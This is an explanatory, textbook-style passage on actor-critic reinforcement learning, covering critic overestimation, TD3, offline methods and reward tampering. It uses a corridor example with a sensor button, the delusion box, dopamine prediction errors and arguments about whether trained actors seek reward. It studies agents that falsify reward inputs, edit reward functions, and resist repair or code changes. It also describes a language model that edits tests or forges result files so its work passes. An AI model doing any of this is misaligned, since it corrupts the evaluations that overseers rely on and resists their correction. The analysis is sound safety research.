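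Soft actor-critic, or SAC, keeps the actor's choices random on purpose. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximize the sum over all steps of

reward + temperature × entropy of the actor's choice

For a given set of scores, the actor's update pushes each action's probability toward a value proportional to e^(score / temperature). If the critic scores right at 0.66 and left at 0.39 in cell B of the corridor, right gets a probability of 0.57 at a temperature of 1 and 0.94 at a temperature of 0.1. A slightly inflated score therefore has a limited effect at a high temperature, but a greatly inflated one still gives its action most of the probability.

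For continuous actions, SAC's actor computes an action from the state and a random noise vector. Once the noise is drawn, the action is a smooth function of the actor's parameters, so the critic's slope can train the actor as it does in DDPG. SAC also adjusts the temperature automatically to keep the average entropy near a target. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their scores to update both the actor and the critics.

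In the simulated tests, DDPG made no progress with a four-legged robot or a humanoid, while SAC learned to control both. Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a small four-legged robot in the real world. It learned to walk on flat ground in about 400 episodes, or two hours, and could then walk up and down a slope and descend steps without further training.

### Planning with a learned value

A planner searches for high scores each time it chooses a move. It uses a model of the environment to imagine several sequences of moves and scores each with the k-step target from critic training, using imagined rewards instead of observed ones. It then makes the first move of the highest-scoring sequence. That sequence may score highest because of an error in the critic or the model.

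Model errors can build up because each imagined step starts from the previous one. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that trains on imagined steps and limits the range of the target critic's scores to account for this buildup. The limit doesn't apply to the scores that train the actor, because a score held at its limit has no slope for the actor to follow.

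### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose a state has five actions, all truly worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest of the five scores averages about 1.16, and it is positive unless all five errors are negative, which has a 1 in 32 chance. With 100 actions, the highest score averages about 2.5. Selecting the action with the highest score causes this overestimation, even though each action's score is right on average.

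The same kind of selection happens without a gradient when a program generates 100 responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. However, according to Yang and colleagues, training language models with off-policy actor-critic methods remains largely unexplored.

Bootstrapping compounds the error. If every reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and each target includes the highest of five such scores, the critic's average score x settles where x = 0.9 × (x + 1.16), at about 10.5. This assumes fresh, independent errors at every update. In practice, errors persist between updates and are similar for neighbouring actions, so the size of the effect varies from task to task.

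An actor that only climbs a slope never computes a maximum, so it was less clear that it would have the same problem. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does. They compare two small updates from the same starting point, one up the critic's slope and one up the slope of the true value. On average over states,

critic's score for the critic-trained actor
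≥ critic's score for the truth-trained actor
≥ true value of the truth-trained actor
≥ true value of the critic-trained actor

The first and last inequalities hold because each update is the best small step for its own objective. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underrate the truth-trained actor. The critic therefore scores the actor it has trained either correctly or too highly. One update may add very little overestimation, but the critic then trains on the new actor's choices, and the error can grow.

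### An unvisited cell in the corridor

Suppose there is also a cell D next to B, and a third move in B leads to it. The only move from D ends the episode with a reward of 0, so D is worth nothing. The agent has never visited D, and the critic, generalizing badly from other cells, scores it at 5. The critic scores B at 0.9 and C at 1.

The first step into D gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0.9 = 3.6. Going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. If the actor starts with equal preferences for the three moves and has a step size of 1, this single update raises the probability of entering D from 0.33 to 0.95. The critic, with a step size of 0.5, also raises its score for B from 0.9 to 2.7, so the critic's error begins to spread towards A.

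A planner would be misled even sooner. From B, it would score going right twice at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and entering D at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it would choose D without any training on that move.

Visiting D also corrects its score. The move out of D has a target of 0, so each visit halves the score, first to 2.5, then to 1.25 and then to 0.625. Entering D looks better than going right as long as D's score is above C's, so the mistake lasts three visits. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) note in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that errors like this can even be useful, because they send the agent to places it knows little about.

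Suppose the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded moves, none of which enters D. In a critic that scores actions, the same error would appear as a score of 4.5 for entering D from B. When the critic trains on a recorded move from A to B, the target uses the action the actor would take next, which is to enter D. This makes the target 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, although going right from A is worth at most 0.81. The data contain no record of what happens in D, so more training on them spreads the error without correcting it.

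### TD3 and the lower of two critics

To test whether overestimation occurs in practice, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger trained DDPG for a million steps on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared the critic's average score over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from 1,000 new episodes started from states in the replay buffer. The critic's scores were clearly too high for both robots.

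A further test on Hopper helps separate the critic's part from the actor's. With a fixed actor, the critic's scores converged to similar values with or without slow target networks, though they were noisier without them. When the actor was also learning from those scores, they diverged without slow target networks.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger's method, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3), makes three changes to DDPG. It trains two critics on a shared target that uses the lower of their scores. It updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. It adds a little noise to the next action in the target, so a narrow spike in the critic's scores has less influence.

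In the five-action example, suppose the first critic chooses the action and a second critic, with independent errors, also scores it. The second critic's score averages 0, and the lower of the two scores averages about −0.10, a slight underestimate. If both critics made identical errors, the lower score would still average 1.16. Real critics fall between these two cases because they share a replay buffer and a target.

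The table gives the return at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. The second column shows results for TD3 without the two-critic rule. The third shows results with that rule replaced by double Q-learning, an older method in which each of two critics supplies the other's target and no minimum is taken.

| Task | TD3 | Without the two-critic rule | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |
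| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |

The minimum made a large difference on three tasks but little on HalfCheetah. When Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger added it to their retuned version of DDPG with no other change, Ant's return rose from 564 to 3,819, but HalfCheetah's fell from 8,401 to 6,470. Pessimism can therefore lower returns. They still consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the actor avoids actions with low scores and so doesn't spread the error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, argues similarly that underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation pulls the actor towards actions that only look good.

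### Learning from fixed data

Learning only from recorded data is called offline reinforcement learning. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic scores a critic gives to actions that the data don't cover. In one experiment, a DDPG agent controlled the simulated Hopper while a second learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its critic's scores diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. Both agents used the same algorithm, but only the first collected data on the actions its critic overrated.

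Even when the recordings came from a trained expert, the offline agent soon learned to take actions the expert never took, and it failed to learn the task.

One remedy is to restrict the actor to actions like those in the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup do this with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). A generative model proposes such actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In the corridor, BCQ would let the actor go left or right from B but not enter D. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if moves have fixed outcomes, this source of error disappears exactly when the policy uses only moves in the data. In all their tests, BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data. But the restriction also prevents the agent from discovering good actions that nobody recorded.

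Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the critic instead. Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, trains it to minimize

weight × (log Σₐ e^Q(s, a) − average score of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared TD error

The logarithm is close to the highest score when one action scores far above the others, so the first term lowers scores that are high without support from the data. In B, with scores of 4.5 for entering D, 0.9 for right and 0.73 for left, 95% of the downward push falls on entering D. The recorded actions also get an upward push. With a large enough weight, the critic's average score for the actor's choices is at or below their true value. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved this for critics that store a separate score for each action and for some simpler kinds of function, but not for deep networks in general.

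Researchers measured how far the trained policy's predicted value was from its true value on three Hopper datasets. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and the other two combine data from policies of different quality. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the actor close to the data.

| Dataset | CQL | Lower of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4 |
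| Mixed | −11 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium and expert | −43 | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +66 |

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of critics was not enough, even with twenty critics. The lowest score helps only when at least one critic gives a reasonable score. Without data on an action, every critic may score it far too high.

CQL's policies also performed better than those of unmodified soft actor-critic. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, they scored 58, 49 and 111 on the three datasets, compared with 1, 4 and 2. Imitating the recorded actions scored 29, 12 and 112. CQL therefore improved on imitation most where the data contained poor behaviour, and gave no advantage over it on the dataset that included an expert's behaviour.

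A simpler remedy is to cap the targets. *B3C* (2025), which trains several agents together from fixed data, caps the next action's score in each target at the best return in the data. With a cap of 1, the target for going right from A would fall from 4.05 to 0.9, close to the true 0.81. The actor in B would still prefer to enter D, because the cap doesn't change the critic's score of 4.5 for that action. B3C therefore also trains the actor to imitate the data.

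### Whether critics are now too pessimistic

Recent comparisons still favour taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates when agents learn by acting in simulated robot tasks. *ADDQ* (2025) adjusts double critics to the uncertainty in each state, but without the minimum it fell far short of the standard method. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) uses critics that predict the whole distribution of returns, not just the average. These critics have the same bias, and choosing the distribution with the lower average was crucial for stable training.

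Reducing overestimation also helps methods without a separate actor. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two action-scoring functions, each providing the other's training targets. Across 57 Atari games, it outperformed Double DQN, a standard method with a single trained network, and overestimated less.

Researchers disagree about which error remains. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that methods such as TD3 still overestimate, while *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) stresses that TD3 can underestimate. Both can be right, because in the five-action example the same rule leaves an error between −0.10 and 1.16, depending on how similar the two critics' mistakes are.

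That is a reason to adjust the amount of pessimism. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) derives a limit on overestimation that depends on the critic's uncertainty, and lowers the targets accordingly. *Mitigating Estimation Bias* keeps pessimistic targets but uses two actors to explore more optimistically.

Other researchers would rely less on pessimism. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, reports that normalizing the critic's internal features and periodically resetting parts of the network could replace some of the usual corrections. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) argues for optimism when the actor's network is small. It also cites evidence that layer normalization, one way to normalize those features, improves value estimates but leaves some overestimation.

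Even so, pessimism remains in current robotics work. *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026) describes a method that trains an ensemble of critics and updates the actor with the lowest score from a random subset. Two earlier ensemble methods, REDQ and RLPD, used the average of all the critics for the actor update.

Taking the minimum of two critics' scores is a sensible default for an agent that keeps collecting data, but the HalfCheetah result is a reason to also run the same task without it. With fixed data, the method also needs a constraint on the actor or a penalty on scores the data doesn't support.

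### Signs to watch

The clearest warning is a critic's score that rises while the measured return does not. An engineer can check for this as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger did, by comparing the critic's scores with the returns of fresh episodes. The actor should run without exploration noise. For soft actor-critic, the comparison must include the entropy bonus in the return, because the critic predicts that too. A gap that grows during training matters more than a small constant one. Other signs can appear without new episodes:

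- Some scores are impossible. No state in the corridor can be worth more than 1, so a score of 5 for D is wrong before anyone visits it.
- The critic's scores swing widely or grow without limit. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a comparison on Atari games, the offline methods that performed best also had stable value estimates.
- The critic's error falls on its training data but rises on experience kept out of training. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes this use of a separate validation buffer to detect overfitting.
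- Several critics disagree much more about the actor's preferred actions than about the recorded ones. Agreement is weaker evidence, since critics trained on the same data can share an error.
- The actor increasingly chooses actions that are rare or absent in the data.

Scores well below the measured return suggest the opposite problem, especially if the actor has stopped improving. An engineer can then try a milder correction, such as a weighted average of the lower and higher scores.

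Overestimation is worst when training uses fixed data, but in that setting fresh episodes, the most reliable check on the critic's scores, may be too dangerous or expensive to run. A small gap between score and return also doesn't show whether the actor has come to value high scores, and it doesn't rule out tampering with the reward itself, because tampering would raise the measured return too.

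## Finding where the evaluation can be corrupted

To find where an agent could tamper with its reward, an engineer has to examine whatever produces the reward.

The actor learns from a single number, the TD error or an advantage built from several TD errors. It gets no other information about what the designer wanted. Sensors, programs and people produce the reward used to compute that number, and they are part of the world the actor acts in. Some actions may therefore raise the number without accomplishing the task.

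*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this machinery the reward process. It includes sensors, a reward function that converts their readings into a number, and often some way for the user to update that function. Reward tampering occurs when the agent inappropriately influences this process. The paper distinguishes tampering from gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without interfering with the process. For example, the bonus for every arrival in C encouraged gaming.

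Wireheading is an older word for tampering. It comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. Writers disagree about how much the word covers. Everitt and colleagues apply it to changes in the reward function or its output. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses it for any corruption of an agent's internal structure that brings maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal, including false observations and beliefs. For an actor-critic system, it helps to limit the word to interference with the process that produces or reports the reward, because interfering with only the critic's predictions has very different effects.

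### What the reward function reads

In the corridor, the reward function gives 1 when the exit sensor fires and 0 otherwise. Suppose a button in A also makes the sensor fire. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A, with the episode still running. The reward function is unchanged, but the sensor reading it depends on is false. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input.

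The agent has learned to go right almost every time, and the critic scores A at 0.81. While exploring, the agent presses the button once. The TD error is

1 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = 0.919

whereas going right from A now gives a TD error of 0. If the actor had a probability of 0.9 for going right and 0.05 each for going left and pressing, one update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of pressing to 0.21.

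Pressing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If the agent keeps pressing, the critic's score for A approaches 10. With a step size of 0.5, it passes 9 after 44 presses. The scores for B and C change too, since both cells are now on the way to the button.

| Cell | Value, always going right | Value, heading for the button |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 10 |
| B | 0.9 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 8.1 |

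An agent in C is one move from the exit, but leaving is worth 1 and turning back is worth 8.1.

Once A's score reaches 10, a press gives a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The critic now predicts the reward accurately, and that accuracy passes the corruption on to the actor, so a better critic would not prevent the problem.

The arithmetic alone doesn't show that pressing the button is cheating, because the same numbers would describe a success if the designer had wanted the agent to stand in A and press it. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard description of the environment by its states, actions and rewards isn't enough to identify tampering. One also has to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what the designer assumed about it.

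In their terms, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its reward. Pressing the button meets both conditions. An incentive in this sense only describes what would increase the agent's reward, and training may or may not lead a particular actor to do it.

Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can stick small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It earns the most by covering all four squares of its view with these pictures and then going to the goal area. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so Everitt and colleagues define input tampering by how the readings relate to the features that matter for the task, such as where the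 diamonds are.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines an extreme case of input tampering. It imagines a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. At every step, the agent gives the box a program, which the box runs on the incoming observation before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use the box, assuming idealized agents that had unlimited computing power and had explored enough to suspect that the box existed.

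A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can have the box replace every reward with the maximum, 1. Suppose it believes with probability P that the box exists, and r is the average reward it would then earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if a world without a box always pays the full 1. Using the box is therefore better whenever

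P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that would earn an average of 0.5 without the box will start using it by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it would earn 0.9, it will start by the time it is 91% sure.

Changing the agent's objective often doesn't help. An agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations uses the box to display the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because output it wrote itself teaches it nothing about the outside world.

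Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information. It can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. Everitt and colleagues note that blindness can also harm a reward-seeking agent if the agent and the reward function share sensors, and that separate sensors remove this problem. In the corridor, the agent doesn't use the exit sensor to determine which cell it is in, so it loses no information when that sensor gives false readings.

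In a further version of the thought experiment, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau worked through a simple case in which the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The reinforcement-learning agent already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes the agent. The corridor creates a milder version of this incentive. If a designer disabled the button while the agent stood in A, the agent's best possible return would fall from 10 to 0.81, so any action that prevented the repair would preserve a much higher return.

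### The reward function itself

An agent might also change the reward rule. If the corridor's agent could edit the program to give a reward of 100 for every move, moving around the corridor forever would have a value of 1,000, even with a perfectly reliable sensor. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could perhaps use it to set its own score.

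People often train or correct a reward function while the agent is running, which gives the agent another way to influence it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this feedback tampering with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can step on squares that reverse the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds, and it earns the most by making both rewards positive and collecting everything. Walking around the user would also count as tampering, because the designer was relying on the correction.

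An engineer looking for weaknesses can run the reward function on any made-up reading and check the output. But to test the sensors that supply the real readings, the engineer has to set up situations in the world, and nobody can set up every situation a capable agent might bring about.

A language model that writes code for a test suite could tamper with its reward in two ways. It could edit the tests, which would change the reward function, or forge a results file that the tests read, which would change the function's input. Writing code that handles only the tested cases would be gaming rather than tampering. The actor receives the same reward for all three.

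Tampering with a component benefits an agent only if its reward depends on that component. Majha and colleagues use causal diagrams to trace these dependencies. An agent gains from falsifying its observations if its reward depends on them, but not if the reward depends directly on the true state of the world. For example, a cleaning robot that lost reward for every piece of dirt it saw would gain by closing its eyes. Rewarding the robot for what it believes about the room would remove that incentive, but could give it a reason to alter its beliefs. In the researchers' simulations, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently tampered in the ways the researchers had identified from the diagrams.

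### The critic's scores and training data

An agent may also be able to change its own learned parts. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) models an embedded agent, whose program is part of the environment it acts on, so its next policy can depend on its current policy, the state and its action. The model can also represent damage to a value function, which is the critic in an actor-critic system.

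Suppose A has a second button, which sets the critic's score for A to 50 and gives no reward. The table compares the two buttons for an agent that starts with A scored at 0.81 and presses one of them forever. For the critic button, we assume that A's score stays at 50 after the first press.

| | Sensor button | Critic button |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per press | 1 | 0 |
| Return from pressing forever | 10 | 0 |
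| TD error of the first press | 0.919 | 44.19 |
| TD error of later presses | positive, shrinking to 0 | −5 |
| Advantage of the first press, λ = 1 | 9.19 | −0.81 |
| Critic's final score for A | 10 | 50 |

The critic button's first TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.81 = 44.19, as if the press had gone far better than expected. Every later press gives 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5. With λ at 1, the first press is credited with the discounted sum of all these errors, which is −0.81 (the return of 0 minus A's original score), so the actor learns not to press. With λ at 0, the first press is credited with only its own error of 44.19, and the actor becomes much more likely to press again before the later negative errors reduce that probability.

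The first error also depends on when the program computes A's score. The error is 44.19 only if the program stored A's old score before the press. If it computes both scores after the press, with the altered critic, the first error is also −5.

Once the agent stops pressing, ordinary training repairs the damage. With a step size of 0.5, an agent that keeps bumping into the wall in A lowers the score from 50 to below 1 in 77 moves. A button that raised every score equally would attract the agent even less, since it wouldn't favor A over the other cells. Tampering with the critic alone can still ruin a training run, but the real rewards work against it, whereas they reinforce pressing the sensor button.

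False training data can do more lasting harm. Suppose the agent could add a record to the replay buffer showing that a press earned 1, although the sensor never fired. A critic that scores actions could then learn that pressing is worth 10. Further training on the same records would not correct this estimate, but fresh episodes would, because their measured return from pressing would be 0.

The critic can also mislead the actor without any interference, as when it scored the unvisited cell D at 5. That error shrank with each visit to D, but pressing the sensor button supports the high score for A.

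### Training without a critic

Removing the critic doesn't close the opening, because the reward still comes from outside the actor.

Suppose GRPO trains the corridor's actor on groups of four episodes that start in A and last at most ten moves. In one group, the actor goes straight to the exit in three episodes, for a return of 0.81 each, and presses the sensor button ten times in the fourth, for a return of 6.51. The advantages are 1.73 for the presses and −0.58 for the moves to the exit, the same as for one correct answer among four attempts at a maths problem. If the actor presses the button on every move in a later group, all the advantages are 0, and nothing in the update leads it back to the exit.

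Everitt and colleagues note that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment that computes the rewards. An actor that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't tamper with its rewards during training, but it could still learn to do so from recordings in which another agent did.

### The rats behind the word

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to stimulate particular places in their brains through an implanted electrode. Everitt and colleagues describe rats that even forgot to eat and sleep. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, writes that people with electrodes also stimulated themselves, and that subjects in such studies would avoid many other rewards to do so.

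When human patients rated how the electrode stimulation felt, the most reinforcing stimulation was not always the most pleasant. This complicates the usual explanation that the electrode caused intense pleasure. Redish uses "reinforcement" to mean any mechanism that makes an agent more likely to return to an action. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later separated reinforcement from pleasure in rats by watching the rats' facial expressions. Altering signals carried by dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, changed how rewards affected behavior but did not change the expressions of pleasure. Altering opioid signals did change the expressions. A machine's reward signal is also only reinforcement, and the button example works whether or not the agent feels anything.

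The electrode's counterpart in an actor-critic system is less clear. Everitt and colleagues class the stimulation as tampering with the reward function. But it also releases dopamine, and the firing of dopamine neurons resembles a TD error more than a reward.

### Dopamine as a TD error

In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his team found that dopamine neurons fire in a burst when a surprising reward arrives but not when a cue has predicted it. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* how this finding led to a landmark 1997 paper on recordings from macaques. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons responded to unexpected rewards and to cues that predicted a reward. These neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived.

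TD errors in the corridor behaved in much the same way. As the critic learned, they shrank at the exit and appeared at earlier moves. In an experiment, the response to the first cue persists because nothing earlier predicts when that cue will come.

Barto suggested in 1995 that dopamine neurons send the same error to a critic and an actor. In his proposed network, the error changes connections that were recently active. In the actor, a connection must also lead to the chosen action to be changed, so other actions get no credit or blame.

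The actor and the critic would both lie in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. A common proposal puts the critic in the lower (ventral) part of the striatum, the largest of these structures, and the actor in the upper (dorsal) part. The same error would then have to reach both. But according to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different activity patterns, many of which don't look like TD errors. The resemblance is clearest in the pathway to the ventral striatum, so the evidence supports the critic's proposed location better than the actor's.

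A stricter test uses blocking, an effect that Leon Kamin discovered in rats in the 1960s. An animal first learns that a lamp predicts food. The experimenter then presents the lamp and a tone together, followed by the same food. The animal learns little about the tone, because the lamp already predicts the food and leaves no prediction error to learn from. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports a matching pattern in dopamine neurons, which do not respond when a blocked cue appears alone and no reward follows, but fire if a reward does follow.

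Dudhabhate and Costa also describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues in which artificially stimulating rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking task restored learning about the blocked cue. This is strong evidence that dopamine drives the learning and doesn't merely accompany it. It also suggests that an electrode that activates dopamine neurons could insert an error directly, bypassing both the reward and the critic's prediction.

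### Drugs as an error that learning cannot cancel

The TD error from the sensor button shrinks to 0 as the critic learns to expect the reward. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs are different because they raise dopamine directly, however well the animal predicts them. Apart from a small difference in discounting, his formula is

TD error = max(reward + γ × score next − score now + D, D)

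where D is the dopamine surge caused by the drug.

Suppose leaving the corridor delivers a drug with a reward of 1 and a D of 0.025, the values in one of Redish's simulations. If the formula had only the first of its two terms, D would add to the reward, and C's score would settle at 1.025. The maximum keeps the error at or above 0.025, so the score never settles. With a step size of 0.5, each exit after C's score has reached 1 adds 0.0125, so 800 exits bring the score to 11. The scores for A and B rise too. This critic becomes less accurate with experience, unlike the one that learned about the sensor button.

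Redish doubted that values in the brain rise without limit. When he made dopamine 1% less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations gave similar results.

The model accounts for some features of addiction. Higher prices reduce drug use, but less than they reduce the consumption of ordinary rewards. In the model, this sensitivity to price weakens further with use, because the drug's value keeps growing while the cost stays the same. The model also predicts that an experienced animal will have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. An experiment with rats trained on cocaine found both. *Disordered gambling* notes that tests in humans have been less conclusive. It also objects that the model gives drugs a unique power to cause addiction, although gambling involves no drug.

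Blocking provides a sharper test. If a drug always produces a positive error, an animal should learn about the tone even when the lamp already predicts the drug. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this prediction. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) summarize the evidence in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* and report that blocking still occurs with addictive drugs. The formula also rules out a negative error when a drug arrives, which *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected* (Marks, Kearns and colleagues, 2010) tested. According to Lehmann and colleagues, smaller-than-expected drug rewards reduce lever pressing, which suggests that negative errors are possible.

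Lehmann and colleagues then tested the model's central prediction, that dopamine neurons come to respond more strongly to drug cues than to other cues. They trained rats with three tones, which signalled sugar water, an infusion of the short-acting opioid remifentanil, or nothing. In 21 dopamine neurons, responses to the sugar and drug cues did not differ significantly. A weak dose can't explain this, because the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar. Their neurons also responded more strongly to the sugar cue, the sugar itself and even the tone that signalled nothing than did neurons in rats that had never received the drug. The drug seems to have made the neurons more responsive in general.

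A sample of 21 neurons could miss a small difference, but Redish's model predicts a difference that keeps growing. The choice of drug leaves more room for doubt, because remifentanil raised the neurons' firing over tens of seconds, whereas the model concerns brief surges and Redish based it on cocaine. A second experiment, in which one cue signalled water and another signalled water plus remifentanil, also found similar responses to both cues. The rats' behavior was more reactive to the drug cue, so a selective dopamine response can't explain that cue's greater power.

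Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between dopamine signals and TD errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they expect researchers to substantially revise or abandon the TD theory of dopamine. Small changes to the TD rule can explain some exceptions, such as the gradual rise in dopamine release as an animal approaches a fully expected reward. Other findings are harder to explain, especially that dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. Some researchers therefore propose that dopamine signals errors in predictions about many features of the world, including value. If they are right, an electrode that drives dopamine neurons could change what an animal expects to happen as well as what it works for.

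## Predicting whether the actor will seek the score itself

Pressing the corridor's sensor button forever is worth 10 and leaving is worth at most 1, but we can't tell from these values alone whether a trained actor will press it. Researchers disagree, partly because they have different agents in mind. The answer depends on whether the agent has already pressed the button, whether it can predict what pressing it would do, and whether it consults a score when it chooses or only learned from scores during training.

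An actor that leaves through a working exit completes the task and gets the reward, so its behavior is consistent with seeking either one. The designer can distinguish these goals by disconnecting the exit sensor. The actor can then either complete the task by leaving, for a reward of 0, or press the button for a reward of 1 without completing the task. An actor that reliably presses the button has reward as a goal, in the sense used here.

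### An agent that infers its goal from reward

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealized agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Designers send a large reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion, and that it gives the agent an incentive to take over the provision of its own reward.

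In the corridor, every reward during training followed an exit, and every reward also followed a signal from the sensor. "Leaving earns reward" and "the sensor's firing earns reward" fit the data equally well, so the data can't shift the agent's confidence from one to the other. A single press can. If leaving is what counts, the press wastes a step and lowers the return from A from 0.81 to 0.729. If the sensor is what counts, the agent can go on pressing for a return of 10. With p as the agent's confidence in the sensor hypothesis, a trial press is worthwhile when

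p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0.729 > 0.81

This holds for any p above about 0.009, so an agent that is 99% sure the button is useless should still try it. If a failed press ended the episode with no reward, the threshold would rise to about 0.08.

The designer might then rewire the button so that the reward program ignores it. The agent would learn that a firing sensor isn't enough, but it could still suppose that the number the program sends is what counts. Every reward it has received arrived as such a number, so its experience can't disprove this version of the hypothesis.

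In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The corridor alone is far from enough to support that conclusion. The agent must also be able to reach the reward process, test its hypothesis easily and, most importantly, choose actions based on the reward it expects from them. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans towards a learned goal, but the actor's update rule doesn't require planning.

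### An actor that repeats what has paid

Alex Turner, whose view *Two notions of a goal* discusses, has argued that reward is not the optimization target. The case for this starts from the policy gradient. Reward changes the probabilities of actions the actor has taken. For a softmax actor, the average change in the preference for pressing, per visit to A, is

step size × probability of pressing × advantage of pressing

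If the probability of pressing the button is 0, the change is 0 however large the advantage, so an actor that never presses the button is never reinforced for pressing it. Training instead strengthens whatever led to past rewards, which in the corridor means going right.

A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, so the argument depends on how small the probability is. Suppose the actor presses once in a million visits to A and otherwise goes right. The first press takes a million visits on average. With a step size of 1 and the TD error of 0.919 from the previous section, that press raises the probability to about six in a million. If the critic's score for A settles back to 0.81 between presses, the eighth press raises the probability above one half, and the seven presses after the first take only about 190,000 visits in total.

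If the actor can tamper by pressing a single button and it explores enough, habit only delays tampering. Habit protects much better against tampering that takes many steps. If success requires twenty particular moves and the actor makes each with a probability of 0.1, it will complete the whole sequence by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts on average.

Convergence theorems don't show that the actor must end up pressing. Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem guarantees only that the actor will repeatedly come close to points where the gradient is zero, and an actor that presses once in a million visits is already very close to such a point.

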